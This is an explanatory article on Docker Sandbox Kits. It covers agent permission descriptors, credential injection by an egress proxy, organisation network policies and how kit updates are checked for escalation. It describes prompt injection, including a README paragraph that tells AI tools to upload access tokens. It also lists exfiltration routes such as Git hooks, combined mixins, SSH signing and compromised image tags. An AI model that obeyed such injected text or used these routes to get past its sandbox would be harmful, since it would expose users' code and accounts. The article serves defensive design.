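# Agent permissions declared in container images: typed requests, approval at launch and checks on updates

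## Why an agent's access is written down before it runs

Developers can ship an AI agent as a container image, the standard package for much server software. The image can include a list of the access the agent requests (network destinations, credentials, files and ports). The host (the machine that starts the image, together with the sandbox software on it) can approve or refuse that access before the agent runs. Docker, the company that made containers popular, built its Sandbox Kits on this idea. In their third version, published in September 2026, a kit is an ordinary container image with a descriptor, a YAML file that lists what the kit provides and what it needs from the host.

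Phone apps have had permission lists for years. The list has a further use for an agent, because even the agent's author cannot predict what it will do on a given day.

### How an agent works and what can redirect it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) chooses an action, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a network request. The program around it carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again.

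The agent's program keeps a single list of messages, which starts with the developer's and user's instructions, and appends every tool result to it. Any web page or source file the agent opens therefore ends up in the same list as the user's request, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the request as an instruction and the opened text as material to work on. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted text mixed this way in all four agents they examined, the popular OpenClaw and three similar systems.

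In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the project's README contains a paragraph telling any AI tool to upload the file that holds the project's access tokens. The agent may ignore or follow that instruction. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists other sources of injected text, including pull requests, a repository's history, the instruction files that coding agents load at the start, and replies from external tool servers. Warning the model in advance gives limited protection because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, security guidance in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, so later text can override it.

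### Approval prompts, and why people switch them off

The common defence is to ask a person before each risky step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before running commands or changing files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers call the result approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after enough clicking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic grants, and the post argues for replacing manual review. But NVIDIA's security testers, who were not promoting that feature, describe the same habit. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic moved its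 Pro, Max and Team subscribers to a default mode that has fewer routine prompts and keeps some security checks.

Docker goes further and turns off every prompt by default. According to its documentation page *Claude Code*, the sandbox starts the agent with the command `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic calls this flag "unsafe in most situations" and directs users who want unattended runs with it to a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox. Docker's own argument is roughly the same. Prompts exist to stop destructive commands, unwanted network access and unwanted file changes, and the sandbox now does this instead; in Docker's words, "The sandbox itself is the safety boundary." A University of Cambridge guide gives the same explanation. Users can turn the prompts back on. If they don't, the sandbox is the main protection for their files and accounts against an injected instruction.

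Even if users never tired of approving requests, there is a technical reason to put the limit in the operating system or beneath it. Coding agents write and run scripts. A check inside the agent program can detect the call that starts a script but, as NVIDIA explains, not what the script does afterwards. A limit at the lower level covers every process, however it started.

However, a sandbox that blocks everything is useless for most agents, which must at least reach their model over the network, so somebody has to write exceptions. Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. If the list of exceptions is inside the image, it is written by the person who packaged the tool, who probably knows best what it connects to. The list is also fixed before the agent reads any repository. Injected text may lead the agent to try for more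 access, but it cannot add an entry to a list that the host has already read.

One drawback of declaring access in advance is that the author must predict what the agent will need, and has an incentive to request broad access to avoid complaints later. NVIDIA's testers are also wary of standing exceptions. They want fresh approval each time an action would break the isolation rules, and they write that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." Yet the same guidance recommends narrow lists of permitted network destinations to reduce prompts, so the objection applies mainly to broad or dangerous entries.

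### Images, microVMs and the egress proxy

A container image is a packaged filesystem with launch settings and metadata. The Open Container Initiative, which Docker and other companies founded in June 2015, maintains open specifications for building, running and distributing images. Hosts download images by name from a server called a registry.

An image's name usually ends in a tag, such as the `1.0.0` in `claude-mixin:1.0.0`. Unless the registry forbids it, the author can later move that tag to different content, even after a user has approved the image by its tag. A digest is a hash, a string computed from the content, so it identifies one exact image and lets a host verify what it has downloaded.

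A container is an image that a host has unpacked and runs apart from other programs. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Docker runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can act as administrator inside the microVM. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the protection comes from the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

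Outgoing traffic passes through an egress proxy, a program on the host that checks each destination and inserts credentials where the rules require them. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that blocks all outgoing TCP connections, including ordinary web traffic, unless a rule allows the destination.

### One host and one key, from request to behaviour

Much confusion about agent permissions comes from failing to distinguish what an image requests, what the host grants, what the sandbox enforces and what the agent then does. Docker's tutorial *Build a tool mixin* has a small example that shows the difference. It packages Claude Code as a mixin, a kit that adds a tool to an existing environment.

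Its descriptor contains two permission requests. One is for network access to `api.anthropic.com` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The other is to use an Anthropic API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer, in requests to that host. Neither permission implies the other, so if the author had listed the key but forgotten the host, the agent would have had a credential but no permitted connection to use it on, unless another rule allowed one. The entries are only text in a file, where a hostile author can write anything, and at this stage nobody has granted the kit any access.

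The host handles the grant. The user may already have stored an Anthropic key on the machine for other work, but Docker's *Manage credentials* treats storing a key and approving its use as separate steps. When the kit first needs the key, Docker's command-line tool, `sbx`, asks the user to approve the request and the domains that may receive the key. If the user agrees, `sbx` records a credential binding, which holds the approved domains but no secret. In an unattended run, nobody is there to approve the request, so without an existing binding the sandbox still starts but the host withholds the key. `sbx` handles the network entry differently, combining it with the developer's own network rules. Kits that come with `sbx` skip the separate credential approval.

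Enforcement begins once the agent is running. Inside the microVM the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` holds a placeholder. Docker's *Architecture* follows a request outwards from there:

1. The agent prepares a call to the API with the placeholder where the key belongs.
2. The call leaves the microVM and reaches the proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks the destination against the network rules and stops the call if no rule allows it.
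4. For an allowed destination, the proxy fetches the real key from the host's store.
5. It writes the key into the request header and sends the call on.
6. The reply comes back through the proxy, and the key stays on the host.

An injected instruction to print the key would yield a useless string, and an attempt to reach some other server would fail at the third step. But this protection depends on the kit's settings. For tokens from OAuth, a common login method, the kit's author can choose a passthrough option that puts the real token in the sandbox.

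An agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. It may make thousands of pointless calls at the user's expense, using a connection the user approved and a key the agent has never seen. By default, `sbx run` shares the current project directory with write access, so the agent can delete the user's code or leave a Git hook, a small script that Git runs automatically, for instance when the user next commits. That script would run on the host, outside the sandbox, and an ordinary `git diff` would not show it. Docker has also warned that its network filter checks the destination of traffic but not its content, so an agent with access to all of `github.com` could use the site to send data out.

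Suppose the author publishes version 1.1.0 of the mixin, and its descriptor adds a second network host for usage statistics. A version of a kit is an escalation if it requests any access that the existing grant does not cover, so this one is an escalation even if the statistics are harmless. The host system can detect it by comparing the new requests with what the user approved. That comparison will not reveal a version that starts misusing the network host and key already approved, which is not an escalation because it requests no new access.

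### Who may be hostile or careless

The most obvious risk comes from the kit's author. Docker warns that kits run their install commands as root, the account with full privileges, inside the sandbox. To limit the risk, `sbx` accepts kits only from an allowlist of sources, which by default contains only Docker's own registry, Docker Hub. This blocks kits from other registries, but the user still learns little about who wrote a kit. Hostile authors are a problem in similar systems. Pirch and colleagues cite a count by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which in February 2026 documented hundreds of malicious skills, the add-on packages that extend agents such as OpenClaw. Skills differ from kits, so the count doesn't directly apply to kits, but both let a stranger's package affect what an agent can do on someone else's machine. An honest author can also do damage by requesting access to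 a whole domain when a single address would have been enough.

An intruder may also take over an honest author's account and push a hostile image under a tag that users already trust. An allowlist of registries won't block the image, because it comes from the usual registry. Users who have pinned the digest keep the old content, but they also miss the author's security fixes until they update the digest. If the hostile version requests new access, comparing the request with the earlier grant can expose it. An intruder who knows this will try to use only the access that users have already approved.

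The agent can also cause harm without malice, by misreading its task or following instructions that an attacker planted in a file. Pirch and colleagues compare agents with operating systems and treat the language model as an untrusted user, whose every action must be checked by something else. The four agents in their study often fell short of that standard. In all of them, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who subverted one had the same privileges as the other. They did not test Docker's sandbox, whose egress proxy at least runs on the host, outside the machine that the agent controls.

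Users who approve requests without reading them are the hardest to design around. A single request at launch is easier to take seriously than the fortieth request in an afternoon, and it comes before the agent could have been misled. But that one approval covers everything the agent later does with the access, and users are asked for it just when they want the tool to start.

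## What a Docker Sandbox Kit declares

In *Docker Sandbox Kits*, Bisi (2026) describes trying Docker's sandboxes on a MacBook in April 2026. The isolation worked, but the network rules, secrets and mounts existed only in his shell history, so a colleague who wanted the same agent and limits would have had to retype them. A kit puts those settings in a file distributed with the agent.

Docker's *Empty sandboxes break developer experience* gives security as one good reason for kits and adds a "more prosaic" one, that a sandbox without tools and settings is hard to work in. Because kits serve both purposes, a descriptor contains requests for access as well as entries that only set up the environment.

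### The claude-team kit

Docker's *Build an agent workload* shows how to make a kit called `claude-team`, which runs Claude Code with one team's settings. Its directory holds three files:

- `claude-team.dockerfile` is a Dockerfile, the usual recipe for a container image. It starts from a Red Hat base image, installs system packages, creates a user account called `agent`, installs Claude Code and sets the command that starts it.
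- `context.md` contains written instructions for the agent.
- `claude-team.yaml` is the descriptor. It has the same name as the Dockerfile so that the build can find both.

The descriptor's first line, `# syntax=docker/sandbox-kit:3`, is for the build tool. `schemaVersion: "3"` is the format version, and `kind: workload` marks a kit that supplies the whole environment and its launch command. A kit with `kind: mixin` adds to another kit's environment. `displayName` and `description` are for human readers.

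The author defines two values under `args` that a user may change. `version` selects the release of Claude Code to install and defaults to 2.1.278. A pattern accepts only three numbers separated by dots, so nobody can enter `latest` and get an image whose contents depend on the build date. The Dockerfile receives the value as `CLAUDE_VERSION`. `model` accepts `sonnet`, `opus` or `haiku` and takes effect when the user creates a sandbox, so one image works for all three models. Arguments are unsuitable for secrets because their values can remain in the shell history, as Docker warns in its version 2 reference.

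The `provides` line declares `claude@` followed by the version number. Other kits can check it, for example a mixin that works only with certain releases of Claude Code. The line grants no access, and it is accurate only if the Dockerfile installs the version it receives.

### Five entries under "capabilities"

The rest of the descriptor is a list called `capabilities`. Every entry has a type, and the type determines which fields may follow. The network entry is the shortest of those that request access:

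```yaml
- type: com.docker.sandbox/network-policy@1
  config:
    runtime:
      allow:
        - api.anthropic.com:443
```

In the type name, `com.docker.sandbox` shows that Docker defined the type, `network-policy` is the kind of entry, and `@1` is the version of that kind. The rule permits encrypted web traffic to a single host while the sandbox runs. It does not apply during the build, when the Dockerfile downloads Claude Code over the build machine's own network. A reader therefore has to check the Dockerfile as well as the descriptor to find out where the agent's software came from.

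The `credential@1` entry requests the use of a secret that the user keeps on the host. Its main fields are these:

- `service: anthropic` is the name under which the user has stored the key.
- `phase: runtime` ties the request to the time when the sandbox runs, like the network rule above.
- `apiKey` names the environment variable in which Claude Code looks for its key. The setting `proxyManaged: true` fills that variable with a placeholder.
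- `inject` lists the domain that may receive the real key, the request header that carries it, and the format of the header's value.

None of these fields contains the key, so the author can publish the kit in a public registry, and two people who run the same image each use their own account. The entry also has a `description`, here "Anthropic API access". In version 2, `sbx` shows this text to the user who must approve the request. It is free text, so a hostile author could write a reassuring description for a credential the agent doesn't need.

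The `lifecycle@1` entry writes a small settings file with the chosen model before Claude Code starts. Entries of this type can also contain commands that run when the host first sets up a sandbox or each time it starts one. `agent-context@1` supplies the instructions in `context.md`. When the sandbox runs, `sbx` writes a `CLAUDE.md` file in the directory above the user's project. Claude Code reads this file for guidance, and the file points to `context.md`. A `CLAUDE.md` in the project itself stays in place. The instructions in this kit are harmless: read the project's README first, and run the project's checks before reporting a task complete.

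Finally, `sbx@1` declares compatibility, meaning that the image has the shells and user account that Docker's tool needs to launch the agent.

Only the network and credential entries request access to anything outside the sandbox. A reviewer should still read the others, because a setup command can run any program inside the sandbox and the instruction file influences what the model does with its access. An author who wanted to misuse the approved connection to Anthropic could put the instruction in `context.md` without adding a permission request.

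### How the proxy inserts a key into encrypted traffic

The egress proxy has to write the key into a request that the agent has encrypted for Anthropic's server. Normally, a program between the two couldn't read or alter the request. Docker Sandboxes therefore adds the proxy's own certificate authority to the sandbox's list of trusted certificates at startup, so programs in the sandbox accept the proxy as the other end of the connection. The proxy can then read the request, put the key in the `x-api-key` header and forward the request to Anthropic over a new encrypted connection.

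For this reason, the tutorial's Dockerfile has several lines about certificates. Red Hat's image keeps its trusted list in a different place from the one `sbx` uses, so the Dockerfile copies the list and sets four environment variables that point common tools to it. Without this step, tools that read only the old list would reject the proxy's certificate.

Services differ in how they expect to receive a key. Docker's version 2 reference describes the options in most detail, and version 3 carries the same function over into its credential type. A kit author can have the proxy write `Bearer` before the key or combine the key with a username, which Git needs over HTTPS. For OAuth, the kit must identify the address that issues tokens, the placeholder values, the file in which the agent expects to find them and the hosts that will receive the real token. The proxy replaces the tokens in the service's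 reply with placeholders and puts the real tokens back into outgoing requests. If a kit offers both an API key and OAuth and the user has set up both, the API key takes precedence.

The proxy adds the key only to requests for the domain listed under `inject`, even if the network rule allows connections to other domains. For example, if a kit may connect to any address of the form `*.example.com` but lists only `api.example.com` for injection, the agent can contact `files.example.com`, but the proxy will not add the key to that request.

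### Fields and defaults for each kind of access

The `claude-team` kit does not need extra storage, open ports or privileged mode, but other kits do. The table's field names for these three come from version 2.

| Access | Fields | If the kit declares nothing | What an entry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Hosts to allow, with optional ports; version 2 also has hosts to deny | Only the host's other rules apply | An allow entry requests access |
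| Credentials | Service, login method, receiving domains, header | The kit receives no stored credential | Requests access |
| Volumes | `path`, `type`, `size`, `mode` | No additional storage | Configures the sandbox |
| Ports | `container`, `protocol`, `name` | The kit opens no port on the host | Requests access |
| Privileged mode | `security.privileged` | The container keeps its normal restrictions | Requests wider powers inside the microVM |

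**Network.** In the local sandbox, a kit without a network entry adds nothing to what the user or the organisation already allows. The default is different in one of Docker's cloud products, where, according to Docker's *Network policies*, the host combines the allow rules from the policies and the kit. If the combined list contains any rule, the host blocks all other destinations. If the list is empty, the sandbox can reach everything except destinations that a rule expressly denies. A kit that requests no network access could therefore get far more than `claude-team`, which lists one host.

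In version 2, Docker enforces network rules that use exact hostnames, hostnames with a port, or wildcards that stand for one part of a name. The parser also accepts port ranges, blocks of IP addresses and wildcards that span several parts, but Docker marks their enforcement as pending. For example, a kit that denied the private address block `10.0.0.0/8` would pass the parser, but Docker would not yet enforce the rule.

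**Files.** A volume is storage for the sandbox itself, either on disk or in memory, and does not expose the user's files. The user's project enters through the workspace, which the user, not the kit, selects when starting the sandbox. The host also supplies a directory that the descriptor does not list, a shared store of skills that Docker (2026) introduced in its July 2026 release notes. New sandboxes mount this store with write access unless the user opts out. An agent that has followed an injected instruction in one sandbox could therefore alter a skill that an agent in another sandbox later loads, and neither kit's descriptor would indicate this risk.

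Kits can also add host mounts. Docker (2026) lists kit mounts, along with workspace and skills mounts, among the host directories that `sbx ls` reports, according to its November release notes. A kit mount belongs with the requests for access because it exposes files from outside the sandbox.

**Ports.** A published port lets programs on the user's computer connect to a server in the sandbox, for instance to preview a website, while a network rule lets the agent make outgoing connections. In version 2, the host picks a temporary port number and, by default, opens it only on the computer's own internal address. Release 0.51.0 let kits with the necessary permission request a port, subject to the user's approval each time. Eight days later, release 0.53.0 added a setting, `ports.publish` with `approval: none`, that removes the prompt for an automatically assigned port on the internal address.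 Fixed port numbers still need approval.

**Privileged mode.** This mode removes most of the restrictions that separate a container from the kernel beneath it. On an ordinary server, that would endanger the whole machine, but here the container runs in a microVM with its own kernel. Kits usually request privileged mode to run Docker inside the sandbox. This was routine in version 2 because the built-in agents' default images included Docker Engine. For version 3, the notes to release 0.53.0 (11 November 2026) list granting kits the privileged access they request as a new feature, so a valid request in a descriptor was evidently not always enough before then.

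### What types and version numbers add

A typed entry such as `network-policy@1` has defined fields, so the host can reject a malformed entry before anything runs and pass a valid one to the component that enforces it. Network rules go to the proxy, and setup commands go to the code that prepares the sandbox. A program can later use the same fields to compare two releases of a kit. People would understand a README that said "this agent needs the Anthropic API", but a program could not reliably derive a network rule from it, because the sentence doesn't specify which hosts the agent needs, on which ports, or whether it needs them during installation or only afterwards.

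Validation does not show whether a tool needs the access it requests, because a request for a host the tool never uses can be just as well formed as one for a host it needs.

Separate version numbers let Docker change one kind of entry at a time. In the older formats, a single number applied to the whole file. When Docker redesigned the network fields for version 2, the old names became errors in any file marked as version 2, so an author who wanted one new feature had to convert everything. In version 3, Docker has already introduced `agent-context@2`, while the tutorial still uses `agent-context@1`. A kit can offer both, so the same image can serve older and newer hosts. Such kits have worked in local and cloud sandboxes since release 0.51.0.

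A host that doesn't recognize an entry's type has to refuse the kit, ignore the entry or ask someone what to do. Ignoring an entry that requests access is fairly safe for the user, since the agent goes without that access and may fail, but ignoring one that restricts access is dangerous. For example, if a future type made the user's project read-only, a host that ignored it would give the agent more power than the kit's author intended. With a typed entry, the host can at least detect that there is something it cannot enforce, and a carefully designed host would stop there. It could not detect a restriction written as a sentence in a README.

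Docker's *Kits* names the specification in the `docker/sandbox-kit-spec` repository as authoritative. It also warns that some capabilities require a later release of `sbx` or a local sandbox, so even among Docker's own products, hosts do not all support the same types.

Version 2 handles individual fields unevenly. The old network fields cause an error. The reserved credential field `provider` produces a warning and has no effect. The OAuth setting `skipIfEnv` also has no effect, and an author who only checked that a kit loaded would not notice this.

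A kit may be able to work without a credential it requests, so version 2 has a `required` field, which is false by default. Even when the field is true, a missing approval only triggers a warning. In version 0.51.0, Docker fixed a bug that had prevented sandboxes from being created when an optional credential was missing.

### From three files to one image

To publish `claude-team`, the author runs `docker buildx build` and passes it the YAML file in place of the usual Dockerfile. The `# syntax` line selects a program, called a frontend, that can process kits. The frontend reads the Dockerfile of the same name, builds the software and adds the descriptor and `context.md` to the finished image. The command then uploads the image to a registry under a tag such as `1.0.0`. During development the author can skip the upload, because `sbx run` can also build the kit directly from its directory.

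Putting the list of permissions and the software in one image closes a gap in version 2, where the descriptor was a separate file, `spec.yaml`, that named an image to run. An author could sign the descriptor and its accompanying files, but the signature did not cover an image that the descriptor named by tag, so the software could change while the signed list stayed the same. In version 3, one digest identifies both, and changing either produces a new digest. Dupuis's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* therefore presents the kit as an ordinary image that users can pin.

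The digest still does not cover everything that will run. If a setup command downloads a program when the user creates the sandbox, that program may change from day to day. Docker warns about this for signatures in version 2, and the same reasoning applies to setup commands in a version 3 kit. The tutorial avoids the problem by installing Claude Code during the build.

Using an ordinary image also has a drawback, because software without kit support can handle it too. Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* repeats the promise that an organisation can define an agent's access once and have it enforced wherever the kit runs. This holds only on hosts that read the descriptor and have an enforcer for each type in it. A general container engine that started the image without reading the descriptor would apply its own settings instead.

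### How a workload and its mixins combine

A user starts one workload and can add mixins with the `--kit` option. Docker's example adds Playwright, a browser-testing tool, to the Claude Code workload. A mixin contains only the files that its Dockerfile adds or changes. The host places them in the workload's environment, and the workload keeps its launch command, user account and working directory. All the combined kits must use version 3.

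The `provides` lines prevent some conflicts. `claude-team` and the Claude Code mixin from Docker's other tutorial both declare that they provide `claude`, so `sbx` rejects any attempt to combine them. Otherwise, it would be unclear which copy of the program would run.

A sandbox combines the permission requests of all its kits, and its single network policy also includes the developer's own rules. In version 2, a rule that denies a destination overrides any rule that allows it, even one from a different kit, so a mixin can block access that the workload needs. A mixin with no deny rules can only widen the list of reachable hosts.

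Combining mixins can produce access that no single author requested. Suppose a team adds one mixin with a credential for reading packages from its private registry, and another that allows access to a public file-sharing site. Together they let an agent read private code from the registry and upload it to the site. A person who reviewed each mixin separately would find nothing wrong, so the review has to cover the combined list of requests.

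A mixin's permissions also extend beyond the tool that came with it. The network policy applies to the whole sandbox, and the proxy adds a key based on a request's destination. The agent and any other program in the sandbox can therefore presumably use the same connection and key.

Teams that use the same combination repeatedly can publish it as a kit set, a single kit made from several others. The set records each component's digest at build time, so a later change to a component's tag does not alter the set. A set can also include network rules or instructions for the combined environment. Docker recommends keeping a tool's own requirements in its mixin, so they apply wherever the tool is used, and putting access shared by a project's tools, such as access to a package registry, in the set.

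### From `spec.yaml` to a promised standard

The first version of the format was a file called `spec.yaml`. An earlier edition of Docker's *Kits* describes two kinds of kit, mixins and complete agents, which authors could distribute as directories, ZIP files, Git addresses or packages in a container registry. A version 1 kit could also specify where on the host to look for a credential. Version 2, which Docker announced with release 0.38.0 on 6 August 2026, leaves that choice to the user. The kit now names the service it needs, so a stranger who writes a kit can no longer choose which of the user's environment variables it reads.

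Docker announced version 3 at the WeAreDevelopers conference in September. A kit, previously a file that referred to an image, is now an image that contains that file. Docker's built-in agents have also used the new format since release 0.51.0 of 3 November, so a name such as `claude` or `codex` now resolves to a published kit with the movable tag `latest`. Docker recommends version 3 for new kits but still supports the earlier versions. The version 3 tutorials are still labelled "Early Access".

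Docker calls the format an open standard. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* reports that Docker published the specification under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies use and modify it. The licence does not give them a say in later versions, because that would require some form of shared governance. Docker has promised to seek this from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the vendor-neutral organisation that oversees Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers.

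*Docker Commits to Bringing the Sandbox Kit Spec to the CNCF* (2026) announced the commitment on 24 September. In a statement that Help Net Security printed with the launch news, Chris Aniszczyk, the CNCF's chief technology officer, welcomed the use of standard images and looked forward to working with Docker on neutral governance, but he did not announce that the foundation had accepted the project. On 13 October Bisi still described the move as planned, and Docker's documentation still refers readers to the company's own repository for the authoritative text. Until the transfer, Docker decides what `network-policy@1` means and when a second version replaces it.

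## What the host approves at launch

Suppose a colleague has published the `claude-team` kit on Docker Hub with the tag `1.0.0`, and a developer starts it with `sbx run` followed by the image's full name. Before the agent appears, `sbx` decides whether to accept the kit and how much of the requested access to grant. Docker explains these decisions across several pages, so the exact order of the earliest checks is partly inferred.

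### The developer, the source and the signature

A company's administrators can restrict who uses `sbx` on its computers by installing a configuration that lists the permitted Docker organisations. Docker then refuses the login of anyone who belongs to none of them. Without a valid login, all `sbx` commands fail except those for logging in and out.

`sbx` also checks the kit's source against its allowlist. `claude-team` passes because it comes from Docker Hub. Since release 0.51.0, the default list has also included kits from Docker Hardened Images, a collection that Docker maintains. A copy of `claude-team` in GitHub's registry would fail until someone added that source to the list. A separate setting, `kit.allowLocalKits`, covers kits that the developer loads from disk.

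A signature check may follow. In release 0.39.0, on 19 August 2026, Docker added signatures for kits and an option to enforce them when `sbx` loads a kit. The signatures use the format of Sigstore, an open-source signing system. With `sbx kit sign`, the author can sign with a private key or use keyless signing, in which Sigstore ties the signature to an online identity such as an email account. The command uploads keyless signatures to Rekor, a public log, by default, but an author can turn this off for a private kit.

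If the developer's host requires the colleague's signature, an intruder who has stolen only the colleague's Docker Hub password cannot pass off a changed image as the colleague's. But enforcement is optional, and a valid signature does not show that a kit's requests are reasonable, because hostile authors can sign their own kits.

`sbx` then reads the descriptor and checks the arguments. A developer who asks `claude-team` for a model outside its list of three gets an error. `sbx` also checks credentials and permissions, and it does all of these checks even when Docker Agent, another Docker program, starts the sandbox. Developers can run `sbx kit inspect` first to read the requests themselves.

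### Which requests lead to a question

Docker's documentation does not describe a single screen that shows everything a kit requests. It mentions an approval prompt for some kinds of access but not for others. The table covers local sandboxes.

| Request | Question to the user | What else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Network destination | None, unless an organisation requires approval for it | Kit, local and organisation rules |
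| Stored credential, kit shipped with `sbx` | None | Whether the user has stored one |
| Stored credential, any other kit | Yes, unless an earlier approval covers it | Whether the user has stored one |
| SSH agent | None described | A forwarding setting, on by default |
| Privileged mode | None described | Since release 0.53.0, version 3 kits that request it receive it |
| Automatically assigned port | Yes, unless the kit has `approval: none` | The kit's permission to request ports |
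| Fixed port | Yes | The kit's permission to request ports |
| Setup commands and agent instructions | None | Acceptance of the kit |

`sbx` may prompt for approval of more than this. According to the release notes for 0.54.0, existing "kit permissions" may need confirmation again after the upgrade, but the notes do not list those permissions.

The SSH entry is likely to get less attention than it deserves. An SSH agent is a program on the user's computer that holds private keys and signs login requests with them. A version 3 kit that declares `ssh-agent@1` gets a connection to this agent if it is running and the user has left forwarding on. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot copy the keys, according to Docker. But a signature is enough to log in. A kit that also lists a Git server among its network destinations could push commits in the user's name, and the documented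 launch would not prompt the user about it. The user can prevent this with the setting `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled`, or by configuring the SSH agent to ask before each signature.

Some access comes from the developer's own options and is not for the kit to request. The main example is access to the project directory, and another is access to the shared store of skills. Docker now describes read-only access to the store as the default, although a diagram on the same page still shows write access.

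### Kit rules, local rules and organisation rules

On a computer with no organisation policy, `sbx` adds `claude-team`'s rule for `api.anthropic.com` to the developer's own rules, and the documented launch has no step for the developer to approve the rule. Docker explains that the developer chooses the kits and a preset for the local policy, and that choosing a kit also adds its network rules. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* recommends starting with the Balanced preset, which allows common development services, and widening it for each project with a kit.

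A hostile author could exploit this. Anyone with a Docker Hub account can publish a kit that allows connections to a file-sharing site. If a developer runs it in the default way, the sandbox has the project's source code and is allowed to send it to that site, and the developer is never asked about the combination. A developer who knows to look can find the rule by inspecting the kit, and can override it with a local deny rule or the `--deny-network` option, because a deny rule overrides any allow rule.

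An organisation policy changes the position of the allow rules. Docker's *Organization policies* sets out which rules count once such a policy is in force:

| Author of the rule | Allow rule without an organisation policy | Allow rule under an organisation policy | Deny rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Does not exist | Grants access | Always blocks |
| Developer | Grants access | Inactive | Always blocks |
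| Kit | Grants access | Inactive | Always blocks |

Suppose the colleague's kit also requests `stats.example.net`, a host that collects usage statistics, and the company allows only its own Git server and `api.anthropic.com`. On the developer's home computer, which has no organisation policy, the agent can reach both of the kit's hosts. On the company's computer, both of the kit's allow rules are inactive, so the agent can reach Anthropic only because the company's rule allows it, and the proxy blocks the statistics host. The developer can't unblock it by adding a local rule with `sbx policy allow network`, which reports that the organisation manages the setting. Docker calls the kit's rules inactive but doesn't say that `sbx` rejects the kit, so the agent presumably starts as usual and only the statistics fail.

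The company's administrators can let the connection through by allowing the host, for everyone or for one team, or by marking it as requiring approval. If the host requires approval, the proxy blocks the agent's first attempt and prompts the developer. If the developer approves, later requests succeed, and the rule that records the answer stays active even though other local allow rules do not. If any rule denies a destination, it stays blocked and `sbx` never prompts the developer about it.

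Organisation policies apply only to members with a paid AI Governance licence, and changes reach their computers within five minutes. These policies also control which directories a developer may share with a sandbox, whereas kits and local rules cover only network access.

Docker's cloud sandboxes instead apply a kit's network rules automatically when the user creates the sandbox, even for a custom kit. Before release 0.54.0, a kit's allow list could replace the network policy of the user's whole account if the user gave no network options.

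### What a credential binding records

The request for the Anthropic key interrupts the launch with an approval prompt. If the host has no key yet, the developer can enter one in the prompt. For a kit that uses OAuth, the developer approves the sign-in procedure instead.

`sbx` saves the answer in a file called `credentials.yaml` in the developer's configuration directory. For `claude-team` the entry would look like this:

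```yaml
bindings:
  anthropic:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.anthropic.com]
```

The key is normally in the operating system's keychain, and `claude-team` needs both the key and the binding. Docker also keeps API keys and OAuth tokens separate, so approving a domain for one does not approve it for the other. If the developer declines, `sbx` writes no entry.

The proxy enforces refusals as well as approvals. When a missing approval blocks authentication on a route that the kit declared, the proxy removes headers such as `Authorization` and `x-api-key` from the agent's requests, so the agent can't get around the refusal by putting another key in the same header. The proxy also removes a custom secret that the user has set up for the same site, which can surprise them.

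Each entry in the file names a service and its domains but not a kit. Docker says that `sbx` prompts the developer when a kit needs a credential "that has no binding". A developer who has approved the Anthropic key for `claude-team` may therefore not be prompted when a stranger's kit requests the same key for the same domain. The stranger's kit could spend the developer's money at Anthropic but could not send the key anywhere else. A GitHub token could allow more damage. As a precaution, the developer can use the `--sandbox` option to store the token for a single sandbox, because `sbx secret set` otherwise makes a service's secret available to all sandboxes.

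Kits shipped with `sbx` need no binding, so a developer who has already stored a key and types `sbx run claude` sees no credential prompt. Docker wrote both the kit and the program that would show the prompt, so prompting would add little protection against Docker itself. But the built-in name points to the movable tag `latest`, so the exemption also depends on Docker keeping control of that tag. The exemption does not cover other people's versions. If a kit extends a built-in agent, the developer must approve its use of the inherited credentials.

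In August 2026, Docker required bindings only for other people's kits in the version 2 format, so an author could presumably have avoided the question by using version 1. The rule now covers every version of the format.

### From setup to the running agent

Once the answers are recorded, `sbx` can create the sandbox. A kit may have setup commands, called install hooks, that need their own access, for example to download packages from a private registry. Version 3 separates this access from the agent's. The kit's author lists the setup domains under `install.allow` and marks the credential with the install phase. The proxy stops adding credentials to requests for those domains before the agent takes over.

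This prevents the agent from using a registry token that only the installer needed. The separation has two exceptions. If any running-phase credential targets the same domain as an install-phase credential, the proxy keeps inserting credentials there, even if the two belong to different services. If the kit requests the same service in both phases, `sbx` applies the running phase's credential settings to both. A reviewer therefore has to read the entries for both phases together.

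After the install hooks run, `sbx` writes the configuration files the kit declared. For `claude-team`, this is the file that specifies the chosen model. Claude Code then starts and shows its own first-run questions, which concern the program's settings and do not change what the host has granted.

### Runs with nobody to answer

Many agents run as scheduled jobs or in continuous integration (CI), where a server automatically tests each change to a program. In both cases, a `claude-team` sandbox without a binding starts without the Anthropic key, even if the author marked the credential as required. Docker calls this a limitation of its enforcement and tells authors not to treat a successful start as proof that the credential is available. A nightly job could start normally and then fail at its first call to the model.

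Since release 0.51.0, a user can add `--no-input` to prevent prompts, including the one for Docker's own login. `sbx` then reports the command needed to continue.

The network rules take effect without waiting for approval, so an unattended first run of a stranger's kit gets access to its network destinations and the project directory, but not the stored credentials. This protects the developer's accounts but does little to protect private source code, unless an organisation policy limits the destinations.

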